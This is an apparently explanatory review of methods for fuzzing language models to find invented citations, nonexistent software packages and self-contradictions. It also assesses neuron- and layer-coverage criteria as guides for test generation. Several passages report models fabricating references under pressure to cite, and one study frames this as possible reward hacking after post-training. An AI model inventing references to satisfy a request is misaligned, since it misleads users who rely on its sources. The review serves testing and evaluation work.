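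These examples matter because Agrawal and colleagues found that many invented titles combined pieces of existing ones. If most of an invented title comes from one famous work, the model may name that work's authors every time it is asked.

### Contradictions about court cases

Dahl and colleagues had no database of correct answers for five kinds of question about American court cases, so they relied only on the argument that two contradictory answers can't both be right, and not on the instability hypothesis. They asked each question twice at a temperature of 1 and used GPT-4 to judge whether the answers conflicted. They tested four models on 100 cases from each of three levels of court.

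The next table gives the share of cases for which GPT-4's own answers clashed.

| Question | Supreme Court | Courts of appeals | District courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual background | 46% | 75% | 71% |
| Procedural posture (how the case reached the court) | 47% | 66% | 73% |
| Subsequent history | 8% | 45% | 48% |
| Core legal question | 57% | 81% | 76% |
| Central holding (the legal rule the case established) | 60% | 83% | 77% |

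The paper treats these figures as lower bounds on the hallucination rate. They are lower bounds on the share of cases in which at least one of the two answers was false. The lower bound on the share of answers that were false is half as large. For example, the 60% clash rate for Supreme Court holdings shows that at least 30% of those answers were false. This difference matters when comparing the figures with the paper's results for questions with known answers, because those results count errors per answer.

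The judge's instructions also weaken the argument somewhat. GPT-4 had to judge whether one answer "accurately reflects" the other, a stricter test than whether both can be true. Two accurate summaries of a long case might include different facts. However, two researchers also labelled 100 of the queries, and GPT-4 agreed with them (0.87 and 0.77, where 1 is complete agreement) about as closely as they agreed with each other (0.79), so it applied much the same standard as they did.

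The method misses errors that a model repeats consistently, and the lowest figure in the table is the clearest example. GPT-4 seldom contradicted itself about what happened after a Supreme Court decision because it usually stated that the litigation ended there. But the Court often sends cases back to lower courts, so some of these consistent answers were probably wrong.

### Stable answers that are wrong

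Dahl and colleagues tested the instability hypothesis on questions with known answers. They took a model's answer at temperature 0, drew ten more at temperature 1, and counted how many matched the original. If stability were a good guide to truth, a model that repeated its answer 80% of the time would be right about 80% of the time.

All four models repeated their answers more often than their accuracy justified. The average gap was 5.7 percentage points for PaLM 2, 9.9 for GPT-3.5, 19.0 for GPT-4 and 42.1 for Llama 2. GPT-4 gave the fewest false answers overall, but the consistency of its answers was a worse indicator of their accuracy than it was for PaLM 2 or GPT-3.5.

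When asked who wrote a Supreme Court opinion, GPT-4 named the wrong author about 80% of the time. Its consistency exceeded its accuracy by 44 points, which implies that it repeated its answer in roughly 64% of samples even though only about 20% of its answers were right. One cause may be that models default to particular names. Llama 2 named Justice Story far too often, and PaLM 2 tended to name Justice McLean. Such a default can make an answer stable even when the model has no information about the case.

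These models date from 2023, so the gaps may differ in size for current models. The calculation still shows that accuracy and stability can differ widely, and that a more accurate model isn't necessarily easier to check by repetition.

### Inventions that return every time

The clearest evidence against the instability hypothesis comes from software packages, the reusable code that programmers download from public registries. A package name resembles a citation because the thing it refers to either exists in a registry or doesn't. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, studied how often models recommend packages that don't exist.

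Spracklen and colleagues generated 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript with 16 models. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models and 21.7% of those named by open models were invented. They counted 205,474 different invented names.

The researchers then reran 500 prompts that had produced invented packages, ten times each. According to IT Brew's *why software developers need to watch out for package hallucinations* (2025), 43% of the invented names came back in all ten runs. If every name had been equally likely to return, each would have needed about a 92% chance per run to produce this result. More likely, some names returned almost every time while others seldom did.

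The choice of prompts favours stable names, since a name that a model produces in nearly every run is more likely to appear in the first. The 43% figure therefore probably overstates how common stable names are among everything the models might invent. But a fuzzer selects its failures in the same way, so the figure is a reasonable guide to what a tester would find when rechecking them.

Another experiment suggests that random sampling is not the main cause of invented packages. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) compared ordinary sampling with always choosing the most probable token. In one set of tests, the average share of invented names across models was 24.7% with ordinary sampling and 19.3% without it, so more than three-quarters of the problem remained. When a model always chooses the most probable token, repeating a prompt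 would normally produce the same invented name, and comparing the answers would not reveal the error.

Comparing several models may not solve this either. *Slopsquatting Is Not Over* (2026), a page from the security company Secure.com, describes a repeat of the study on five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All five invented the same 127 package names. This is a vendor's summary of another researcher's work, so it is weaker evidence than the original experiment. The overlap is also small compared with the 205,474 names in the earlier study, although the two studies tested different models. Still, it shows that agreement between models does not prove that a package exists.

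Package names may be more stable than invented references. They are short and often describe what the code does, so a programming task may suggest one obvious name. A full reference has a title, authors, a year and page numbers, which gives the model more chances to vary. The 43% figure is therefore not an estimate for citations.

### What a consistency test can and cannot catch

A consistency test works best on references whose details the model makes up afresh each time. Suppose a model has invented the article "Thermal Fatigue in Riveted Truss Bridges" and names M. Halvorsen as its author with probability *q* whenever it is asked, and someone different each time otherwise. The chance that *n* separate replies all name Halvorsen is

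    qⁿ

If *q* is 0.3, three replies will all name Halvorsen only about 3% of the time, so the test will almost always find a clash. If *q* is 0.9, three replies will agree 73% of the time and ten replies 35% of the time. More samples help in both cases, but if *q* is 1, every reply will agree and the tester has to ask a different question.

Agrawal and colleagues suggest also asking for the year or venue. An invented article might have the same author in every reply but a different journal each time. The tester would have to allow for real papers that exist in several versions, as in a register check.

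Some fabrications will probably pass even with extra questions. If an invented reference slightly alters a famous work, the model can take all the details from the original. If a fabricated reference has spread through published papers, the model may have learned one consistent set of details in training. A register search is better suited to these cases.

Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that checking publication indexes would detect invented references more accurately than questioning the model. A consistency test is therefore mainly useful to a fuzzer for deciding which references to look up first, or for providing some evidence about those that no index lists. That evidence calls for caution because unlisted works are often obscure, and a model is likely to give unstable answers about an obscure work whether or not it exists.

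## Which prompts produce invented references

Looking up references takes time, so a citation fuzzer needs prompts that often make models invent them. The fuzzer can vary whether the prompt demands references, how many it asks for, the field, the publication dates, the obscurity of the topic, the output format, and whether the model can search. Few studies vary only one of these features at a time, so the evidence is much better for some features than for others.

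### One request in 40 fields

In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models a standard request in 40 fields of computer science. They named a representative paper in each prompt and asked for exactly 10, 20 or 30 related references, in JSON with each part of the reference labelled. They also instructed the models not to return an empty list. A model that could name only six suitable papers therefore had to pad the list or return too few references.

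The researchers ran 22,800 prompts and extracted 331,809 references from the replies. Their verifier found no closely matching title for 50.29% of them. They then checked 800 references by hand. All 400 that the verifier had accepted were real, and 392 of the 400 it had rejected were invalid, so the overall figure is fairly reliable. Because the verifier compared only titles, a reference with a real title and invented authors passed.

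| Model | References with no matching title |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 14.2% |
| GLM-4.5 | 21.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 21.8% |
| Qwen3 Max | 23.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 41.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 45.8% |
| GPT-5 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.5% |
| ERNIE 4.5 21B | 71.9% |
| UI-TARS 1.5 7B | 78.6% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 80.0% |
| Phi-4 | 87.5% |
| Hunyuan A13B | 94.9% |

These rates leave out replies that the software could not read as JSON. UI-TARS produced readable JSON only 49% of the time and Hunyuan 63%, so a tester who requires a strict format can lose a large share of the results. Xu and colleagues did not test a looser format, so their results don't show whether requiring JSON makes fabrication more likely.

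The rate varied widely by field, with averages across models ranging from 28.8% in computational linguistics to 80.2% in digital libraries. For DeepSeek V3.1, the most accurate model overall, it ranged from 2.6% in computer vision to 52.5% in a catch-all category for other computer science.

Some of this variation may come from the papers named in the prompts. In artificial intelligence, every reference from Grok 4 Fast was invalid, and a manual check showed that the model had assembled most of them from the example papers. Copying may also have lowered some rates of invalid references. The most common valid reference in networking was a specialised article on satellite traffic, which the models probably took from the prompt. A fuzzer should therefore try several example papers in each field, and also test the prompt without any.

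The number of references requested had no consistent effect on the share that models invented. If the share stays the same, a prompt for 30 references should yield about three times as many invented references as a prompt for 10.

Repeating a prompt seldom produced the same invented references. Xu and colleagues scored the stability of each model's references as one minus the number of different titles divided by the total number of titles. GPT-5 scored 0.51 for valid references and 0.04 for invalid ones. A tester who reruns a prompt that produced invented references should therefore compare the share of references that are invented, rather than check whether a particular title recurs.

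### Whether the prompt asks for references

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, tested ten models on 101 topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and artificial intelligence. There were three kinds of prompt:

- In free recall, the model had to list at least eight papers on a topic, and cite only papers it was confident existed. One version asked for the most influential papers and another for advances from 2020 to 2025.
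- In selection, the model had to choose five papers from a list in the prompt.
- In the control, the model had to explain the topic without references.

The control prompt told the models not to cite papers or authors, and none of the 3,030 control replies contained a recognisable reference. Naser concludes that the prompt induces fabrication and that models have no intrinsic tendency towards it. But the result doesn't show what models do when a user asks an ordinary question without mentioning references.

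Naboulsi (2026) ran a better test in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, asking the same 900 questions with different instructions added. The questions covered US case law, science and medicine. A third concerned well-known works and a third obscure ones. The remaining third had no correct citation, so any reference given in reply was invented.

Naboulsi tested 12 versions of three open models. Three of the versions were base models, trained only to continue text. The other nine had also received post-training, which is further training to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. The table gives the estimated rates for the post-trained versions.

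| Added instruction | Answers with at least one invented reference |
|---|---|
| None | 34% |
| Write a thorough answer of several paragraphs | 45% |
| Give at least two citations | 74% |

Asking for citations therefore raised the rate by about 40 percentage points, and the demand for a longer answer can explain only about 11 of them. The 34% in the first row also shows that models invent references without being told to cite. But the questions were about particular works, so even the plain version invited a reference.

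The measured increase depends on the method used to check references. For prompts that requested citations, Naboulsi's original procedure gave a rate of invented references of 57%, but it accepted too many database matches. The corrected procedure gave 74%.

Counting answers also makes the effect look larger than counting references would. If a model invents each reference independently 34% of the time, an answer with two references contains at least one invention 56% of the time:

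    1 − (1 − 0.34)² ≈ 0.56

Part of the rise comes from models citing more. In a follow-up with 15 models, Naboulsi measured how much more strongly the request affected post-trained models than base models, using an odds ratio where 1 means no difference. Adjusting for the number of references cut the ratio from 6.75 to 2.28. A citation fuzzer should record both the share of references that are invented and the number per prompt, because a change to the prompt may affect only one of them.

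Asking the base models for citations, by contrast, lowered the share of answers with an invented reference from 9% to under 1%. They seldom cited anything, so the drop doesn't mean their citations were more reliable. The follow-up also included a fourth base model, Qwen2.5 72B, whose rate rose from 48% to 72%.

Another instruction told the models that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation. With it, the share of answers with any reference fell from 68% to 32% across all 12 versions. A fuzzer looking for failures should leave this instruction out, but it should be included in tests of whether careful users are safe.

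### Differences between models given the same prompts

Models that received identical prompts in Naser's audit fabricated references at different rates, so fabrication does not depend only on the prompt. The strict rule in the next table requires a match score of at least 80 out of 100 against a database record, and the looser rule requires 65.

| Model | Unmatched references, strict rule | Unmatched references, looser rule |
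|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5 nano | 23.3% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.5% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.2% | 23.8% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 48.3% | 18.1% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 48.8% | 19.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 49.4% | 18.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8% | 22.8% |

Naser's headline figures use the strict rule, but the looser rule probably gives a better estimate of the true fabrication rate. A separate model with web search checked 75 references that only the looser rule accepted and judged 71 of them genuine, so many of the references that the strict rule counts as hallucinations are real works with wrong details. The highest rate is 2.6 times the lowest under the looser rule, compared with five times under the strict rule.

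The overall fabrication rate also seems to mix two different tasks. Under the strict rule, models fabricated 55.0% of references when asked for influential papers and 74.1% when asked for recent ones, but only 41.7% overall. The overall rate can be lower than both only if it includes other prompts, presumably from the selection task, in which models copied papers from a list.

This matters most for GPT-5 mini, because most of its references may have come from the supplied lists. The totals imply about 606 selection prompts per model, and five choices from each would make 3,030 of the 3,555 references GPT-5 mini produced. Its 11.4% may therefore be weak evidence of how often it invents references from memory.

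Even with these corrections, models differ too much for the prompt to be the whole explanation. Naser found that fabrication was more strongly associated with the choice of model (0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1) than with the field (0.19). It is more defensible to say that a request leads the model to cite, while the model's knowledge and training largely determine whether the reference is real.

Two models appear in both this audit and the 13-model benchmark. DeepSeek V3.1's rate was 28.9% in the audit and 14.2% in the benchmark, while Llama 4 Maverick's was 33.5% and 45.8%. The studies used different fields, prompts and matching rules, so we can't tell which of these caused the differences. Still, the fuzzing prompts that work best on one model may not work best on another.

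### Recent papers and obscure topics

Every model in Naser's audit did 12 to 24 percentage points worse when asked for recent papers than for influential ones, probably because fewer texts in the training data mention recent papers, and some of those papers came out after training ended.

The 13-model benchmark found a similar pattern, with the share of invalid references rising from 27.6% for those dated 2000 to 98.8% for those dated 2025. The models supplied these dates themselves, so the trend may be partly due to models giving invented papers recent dates. Naser's comparison is better evidence for the effect of the prompt because it varied the request.

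Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, studied obscurity by asking 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from "energy", with 8.6 million works in the OpenAlex database, to "school dropout prevention in rural areas", with 32. The researchers scored each reference from 0 to 1 for how well its details matched a real work, and multiplied this by a score for relevance. For 16 models of known size, they fitted the formula

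    quality = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))
    z = 1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19

where *P* is the model's size in billions of parameters (the numbers it learns in training) and *S* is the number of works on the topic. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the predicted quality is 0.57 on a topic with a million works and 0.25 on one with a thousand. Suppose the Tarnholm Bridge were real and a few dozen articles discussed it. A request for articles about that bridge would then be a much harder test than a request for articles about bridges.

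The formula accounts for about 60% of the variation in quality, so it is only a rough guide to which topics to try. Quality can also fall because a model names real papers that are off topic, but this is not the main explanation, since the pattern was similar when the researchers counted only whether each title belonged to a real paper.

Linardon and colleagues, as summarised by Naser, found that GPT-4o fabricated 6% of references on major depressive disorder but 28% to 29% on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder. Familiarity may also explain why Naser found the lowest fabrication rate in artificial intelligence (26.6%) and the highest in structural engineering (50.1%), where less of the literature is freely available online.

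Smith and colleagues also provide the most recent figures for large commercial models. These are average scores for how well the details matched real works, before the adjustment for relevance:

| Model | Authenticity score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.92 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.89 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5 | 0.88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.43 |

A real work with one wrong detail gets partial credit, so a score of 0.92 does not mean that 92% of the references were real. Smith co-founded the company whose verifier produced the scores. The other four researchers ran the human check, and in 301 ratings they found no fabricated reference that the verifier had certified.

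A model with a high average score can still do badly on narrow topics. DeepSeek V4 Pro's quality score was 0.90 for climate change but 0.43 for preventing school dropout in rural areas. GPT-5 scored 0.88 but had a 50.9% rate of invalid references in the 13-model benchmark, a gap that is hard to explain unless much of it comes from differences in topics and prompts. A fuzzer that tries only broad topics will probably find few invented references, especially in strong models.

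### When the prompt supplies a false reference

Some prompts themselves contain invented references. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) introduces AuthorityBench, a benchmark built from 110,282 claims in general knowledge, science, law and medicine. Its 220,564 prompts are split about equally among the four combinations of true or false claims with real or fabricated citations. The researchers also tested the claims without citations.

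Adding a fabricated citation to a true claim raised the error rate in all seven models. The rise was 22.3 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, 19.6 for GPT-5.4 mini, 15.0 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 10.2 for Gemma 4 31B. It was between 3.2 and 3.8 points for DeepSeek V3.2, Phi-4 Mini and Gemma 3 4B. These figures come from a sample of 15,000 prompts, because the researchers could not afford to run every model on the full set.

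Khurana and colleagues interpret this as a failure of reasoning under pressure from authority. But a model that deferred to a citation would accept the claim, and here the claim was true. For at least three of the models, a simpler explanation is that a citation made them more likely to reject the claim it accompanied. That would also explain why fabricated citations reduced errors on false claims by 6.5 to 13.9 points in Llama 3.1 8B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini.

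Most of the effect may not depend on the citation being fake. Real citations raised the error rate on true claims in six of the seven models. For GPT-5.4 mini, real citations raised it by 15.6 points and fabricated ones by 19.6.

Some of the recorded errors may also be defensible. "According to Halvorsen (2017), the Tarnholm Bridge carries trains" is arguably false if Halvorsen never wrote the article, even if the bridge carries trains. "According to" wording was among the two riskiest formats for five of the seven models.

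Khurana and colleagues measured how models judge claims, so their figures can't be compared with the rates of invented references above. A model might repeat a false reference that a user supplied yet rarely invent one, or do the opposite. A fuzzer can test for both by including an invented article in a prompt and asking for three more on the same subject. It should count the supplied article separately from new inventions.

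### Models with and without search

Most of these results come from models answering from memory. Naser chose models that could run without retrieval, and Smith and colleagues tested recall. Naboulsi's models also answered without a search tool.

Xu and colleagues switched on web search and step-by-step reasoning together, so their results don't show the effect of search alone. The average rate of invalid references was 52.7% with both off and 54.8% with both on. GPT-5's rate rose from 42.5% to 59.0%, while ERNIE's fell from 75.8% to 68.1%.

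The rate changed by less than one percentage point for nine of the 13 models. A working search tool would probably have changed it more, so the switch may have done little in many cases. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the settings, which they accessed through a third-party service, may not have activated the developers' own search tools.

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) finds that models with web access still invent references. For comparison, it summarises a study by Algaba and others in which GPT-4o produced 274,000 references from memory for 10,000 papers, and only 40% to 50% existed.

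To measure the effect of search, a tester would need to run the same open-ended requests with the developer's own search tool on and off, and check the logs to confirm that the model searched when the tool was on.

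## What coverage can mean for a language model

A fuzzer can vary the topic, dates and wording of its prompts indefinitely, so it needs a way to tell whether a new prompt tests anything that earlier ones did not. Code coverage can't do this for a language model, because different prompts run nearly the same code and differ mainly in the numbers the model computes. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) tested 15 neural networks, including image classifiers and driving systems, and found that a single random input ran all of the code in most of them.

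### Neuron coverage

A neuron is a unit of a neural network that combines numbers from other units and outputs a new number, called its activation. Pei and colleagues proposed measuring the share of neurons whose activation passes a threshold on at least one test:

    neuron coverage = neurons above the threshold on at least one test / all neurons

The random inputs that ran all of the code activated fewer than 10% of the neurons, so later tests could at least increase the share of neurons activated.

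Suppose a tiny network has five neurons and a tester gives it two prompts about the Tarnholm Bridge:

| Neuron | "When did it open?" | "Who designed it?" | Above 0.5 at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | No |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.1 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.0 | 0.4 | No |

With a threshold of 0.5, the first prompt covers neurons 1 and 4, or 40% of the five neurons. The second prompt adds neuron 2 and raises coverage to 60%, so a coverage-guided fuzzer would keep it as a seed. But the result depends heavily on the threshold. At 0.25 the two prompts cover all five neurons, and at 0.75 they cover only two, both already covered by the first prompt.

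The formula printed in *DeepXplore* counts a neuron as covered only if it is active on every test, which would give 20% coverage here. The paper's description, like later definitions, counts a neuron if it is active on at least one test.

### DeepXplore and its critics

DeepXplore looks for errors by comparing several networks that do the same job. It calculates which small change to an input would make one network disagree with the others and activate a neuron that no earlier test had activated. The disagreement serves as the test oracle. In one case, a driving system correctly turned left on a photograph of a road but turned right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker version.

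The tool found thousands of such errors, and its inputs achieved 34.4% higher neuron coverage on average than the same number of random inputs. However, the tool searched for disagreement and high coverage together, so these results don't show that coverage led to the errors. Pei and colleagues noted that high coverage alone may not expose many errors.

*TensorFuzz* (2018) applied coverage-guided fuzzing to neural networks, but cautioned that coverage methods for ordinary programs don't carry over straightforwardly. Objections to neuron coverage soon followed. The title of *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) states its conclusion. Robustness here means giving the right answer even when someone slightly alters the input. *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (2022) reports doubts about whether raising neuron coverage is a meaningful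 aim when generating tests.

One reason to doubt neuron coverage is that the analogy with code is weak. A bug in a line of code can't appear until the line runs, so finding some bugs requires reaching new code. But *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (Yuan, Pang and Wang, 2021) points out that a neuron below the threshold still passes on its value and can affect the answer. Activating a neuron also doesn't test it thoroughly, because the same neuron may contribute to right answers on some prompts and wrong ones on others.

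Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that a set of only unusual inputs may expose many failures while covering little of a network. A broad set of ordinary inputs may cover much of the network but expose few failures.

### Coverage of a whole layer

Yuan and colleagues proposed measuring coverage by layer rather than by neuron. A layer is a group of neurons that process the input at the same stage, and their activations often rise and fall together. Counting neurons one at a time misses these relationships, and recording only whether each activation passes a threshold discards most of the information in it.

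Their criterion uses covariance, which measures how far two quantities vary together. If *a*ᵢ is the activation of neuron *i* and a layer has *m* neurons, then

    cov(i, j) = average of (aᵢ − mean of aᵢ) × (aⱼ − mean of aⱼ)

    layer coverage = (1 / m²) × Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(i, j)|

The average is over all the tests, and the network's coverage is the sum of its layers' coverage. When *i* and *j* are the same neuron, the covariance is that neuron's variance, so the score rises when individual neurons vary more and when they vary together.

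We can treat the five neurons in the table as one layer. Between the two prompts, their activations change by 0.2, 0.5, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.4, which add up to 1.9. With two tests, the absolute covariances add up to 1.9²/4, or about 0.90. Dividing by 25 gives a layer coverage of 0.036.

That number means little by itself because the score has no maximum. The score can also fall when a tester adds tests. Kim and colleagues give the example of a neuron with activations of 10 and −10, whose variance is 100. Adding two tests with activations of 5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, even though the earlier tests still cover everything they covered before.

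Yuan and colleagues deal with this by updating the score only when it rises, which makes the result depend on the order of the tests. If the tests with activations of 5 and −5 come first, the variance ends at 62.5, but if they come last, the method ignores them and the variance stays at 100. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, changing the order lowered the coverage of the same tests by up to 10.42%. They also found that one layer can dominate the sum and make the others almost irrelevant. They accept that the criterion could still help to steer a search, but not that testers can use it to decide when to stop.

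### Seven criteria on six language models

Most of this work concerned image networks. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested seven coverage criteria on transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. They used BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa, which mainly classify text; GPT-2 and Llama, which generate it; and T5, which has separate parts for processing input and generating output. The largest model had 7 billion parameters.

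The models performed six tasks: translation, summarisation and four classification tasks. The classification tasks were naming the subject of a news story, judging the sentiment of a review, deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers averaged each neuron's activation over all the tokens in a text, which makes the calculation manageable but may hide activity that occurs at only one or two words.

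They asked four questions:

1. Do inputs that cause errors raise coverage more than harmless altered inputs do?
2. Is coverage higher for a more varied set of texts?
3. Is coverage higher for a set of texts from more categories?
4. Does a fuzzer find more errors when coverage guides it?

### Errors and harmless changes

A new input may raise coverage just because it is new. To separate this from the effect of errors, Ren and colleagues started with 5,000 texts that a model had classified correctly and altered them in two ways. Some alterations, such as misspelling "How" as "Htow" in a question, left the model's output unchanged. Others changed the output. For example, misspelling "medicine" as "medicwne" made a model classify two different questions as equivalent.

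The next table shows how much each set raised coverage in GPT-2 and Llama, the two models closest in design to current chatbots. For criteria with several settings, it gives the result for the strictest or finest one. A rise of 0.01 in the first five rows is one percentage point.

| Criterion | What it measures | Rise from harmless changes | Rise from errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | Neurons above a threshold of 0.75 | 0.019 | 0.041 |
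| *k*-multisection coverage | Parts of each neuron's usual range that the tests reach (100 parts) | 0.038 | 0.042 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | Neurons that go above or below their usual range | 0.216 | 0.221 |
| Strong activation coverage | Neurons that go above their usual range | 0.218 | 0.226 |
| Causality-aware coverage | Links between neurons that the tests reveal | 0.001 | 0.006 |
| Layer-wise coverage | Covariance within layers | −0.019 | −0.013 |
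| Layer-wise coverage, upward updates only | The same, ignoring tests that lower it | 0.025 | 0.018 |

A neuron's usual range is the range of its activations on the training data. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) formally defines the criteria that use it.

Errors usually raised coverage slightly more than harmless changes did. Summed across all criteria, settings and model designs, the paper's average increases for harmless changes were about 95% as large as those for errors. Ren and colleagues put the average difference at 0.32 percentage points in their abstract and 0.28 in one passage of their results, while the averages in their table give 0.23. On any of these figures, a rise in coverage mostly shows that an input is new.

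Coverage may still carry a little information about errors. Many of the differences were statistically significant across five random subsamples, but none of those for the two layer-wise criteria were. Causality-aware coverage looks the most promising in relative terms. Its increases across the three model designs total 0.022 for errors and 0.013 for harmless changes, but these values are so small that rounding could account for some of the gap.

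The threshold also matters. At a threshold of 0.25, the original texts already activated every neuron counted in BERT, so no further input could raise its coverage. A fuzzer that keeps only prompts that raise coverage would keep no new prompts at that setting.

### Variety of texts and categories

To examine variety, Ren and colleagues compared 5,000 real texts with two sets made by lightly altering a small number of them. One altered set was the same size as the real set, and the other was larger. The researchers expected the real texts to have the highest coverage and the smaller altered set the lowest.

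On the classification tasks, the coverage scores followed this order in 26 of 33 combinations of criterion, setting and model. Chance alone would produce this order about one time in six, or in five or six of the 33 cases. The printed values for one of the 26 don't follow the order, since T5 scores 0.479 on the real texts and 0.481 on the larger altered set, but this barely affects the result. For translation and summarisation, the order held in 18 of 22 cases.

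The expected order may not always be right. Kim and colleagues had criticised Yuan and colleagues for using the same design. Two texts that look almost identical to a person may produce very different activations, so which set is more varied depends on whether we compare their wording, meaning or activations.

The results also don't carry over reliably from one type of network to another. When Yuan and colleagues ran a similar test on an LSTM, an older type of text network, their layer-wise criterion put the sets in the expected order, but neuron coverage failed to do so at all three thresholds. On the transformers, the original layer-wise criterion succeeded in one of three classification cases, and neuron coverage succeeded in six of nine.

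To test whether coverage rises with the variety of categories, Ren and colleagues measured it on 2,500 texts from one category, 5,000 texts from the same category, and 5,000 texts split between two categories. Coverage rose in that order in 30 of 33 cases. Part of this result was almost guaranteed, because adding texts cannot lower a criterion that counts neurons passing a threshold.

The comparison between the two sets of 5,000 is more informative. In Llama 2, doubling the number of texts in one category raised neuron boundary coverage from 0.313 to 0.327. When the added texts came from a different category, coverage reached 0.450. Activations therefore reflect a change of subject, but a tester who knows each text's category could record that change without looking inside the model.

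### Coverage as a guide for a fuzzer

To see whether coverage helps find errors, the researchers built a fuzzer that replaced words with synonyms, changed tenses and repeated words. It started with 1,000 seed texts and generated 10,000 new ones. The guided versions added a new text to the seeds if it raised coverage. The next table gives the results for classification.

| Guidance | Errors among 10,000 inputs | Reported time |
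|---|---|---|
| None | 1,589 | Not reported |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 | 97 seconds |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 1,815 | 115 seconds |
| Strong activation coverage | 1,801 | 157 seconds |
| All three | 2,045 | 265 seconds |

Combining the three criteria raised the share of inputs that caused errors from 15.89% to 20.45%, so the guided fuzzer found 29% more errors. The abstract reports the gain as 4.56%, but it should say percentage points. The introduction gives it as 3.35%, which matches none of the results. The 15 additional errors from neuron coverage alone could easily be due to chance.

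The gain may not come entirely from coverage. The unguided fuzzer appears to have altered only the original texts, whereas the guided one could keep altered texts and alter them again. Texts with several changes are probably more likely to cause errors, but also more likely to have changed in meaning, in which case a new output is no longer an error. A fairer comparison would let the unguided fuzzer keep the same number of altered texts, chosen at random.

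At the unguided rate, a fuzzer would need about 12,870 inputs to find 2,045 errors, about 2,870 more than with guidance. Guidance therefore saves time only if it adds less time than those extra inputs would take. Ren and colleagues don't report the time for unguided fuzzing, so we can't tell from their figures whether it does. They used the three criteria that need the least computation because the others need a lot of it in large models. Layer-wise coverage, for example, requires almost 17 million covariances for a layer with 4,096 neurons.

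For translation and summarisation, the measure was the fall in BLEU, a score based on how many word sequences a model's text shares with a reference text. BLEU fell by 7.11% without guidance and by 10.65% with guidance from all three criteria, which took about 7,700 seconds, or just over two hours.

None of these errors is a self-contradiction or a fabricated citation. The classification errors resemble violations of an answer-preserving relation, because a model labels two similar texts differently, but the labels are not conflicting factual claims. Ren and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that coverage-guided changes may be more likely to trigger factual inconsistencies in generated text.

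### Coverage without access to activations

All the criteria above need the model's activations, which companies seldom reveal for commercial models. A tester who sees only prompts and answers has to define coverage in terms of those.

The simplest substitute for code coverage is topic coverage, the share of topics on a list that at least one prompt has addressed. Fact coverage is the same measure for entries in a database. Like code coverage, both are useful because a tester can't find failures in areas that haven't been tested.

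But topic coverage gives equal credit for a first visit to any topic, however likely the model is to fail there. Xu and colleagues found that a model may invent references far more often in one field of computer science than in another. A fuzzer would find more fabricated citations by staying with the worst field, although this would reveal less about the model as a whole.

The size of the units matters as much as the threshold does in neuron coverage. A fuzzer can cover a list of 40 fields with 40 prompts, after which the score can't guide it. But if the units are facts, Drowzee's 7,200 test questions would cover less than 1% of its database, assuming each used two facts. Nearly every new question would then raise coverage, so the score would do little to help the fuzzer choose between questions.

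Testers can also measure coverage by grouping prompts by similarity. They convert a large sample of possible prompts into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. They then sort the embeddings into clusters and measure the share of clusters that contain at least one tested prompt. This method requires no list of topics and can detect differences that such a list would miss.

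The most direct evidence for this approach comes from a related method, Input Domain Coverage. It uses a separate neural network to compress inputs into a few features and then measures how many combinations of those features the tests include. Kim and colleagues say that this measure correlates strongly with fault detection. The faults were not contradictions or invented references, so the result shows only that input coverage can sometimes predict failures.

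Clustering could lead a fuzzer to skip questions that would expose contradictions. "Did the Tarnholm Bridge open before 1930?" and "Did the Tarnholm Bridge open in 1930 or later?" would probably fall in the same cluster, so the second question would add no coverage, but a model that answered yes to both would have contradicted itself. A tester can avoid this by always running a question with its reformulations and using clusters only to choose the next question.

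A tester can also define coverage as the share of possible kinds of output that the model has produced at least once. For citations, there might be ten kinds: journal articles, books, reports and court cases, each with or without an identifier, plus refusals and answers without references. Unlike the other substitutes, this one depends on the model's output. If a change to the prompt makes the model cite a court case for the first time, the fuzzer can detect it even if the topic is the same.

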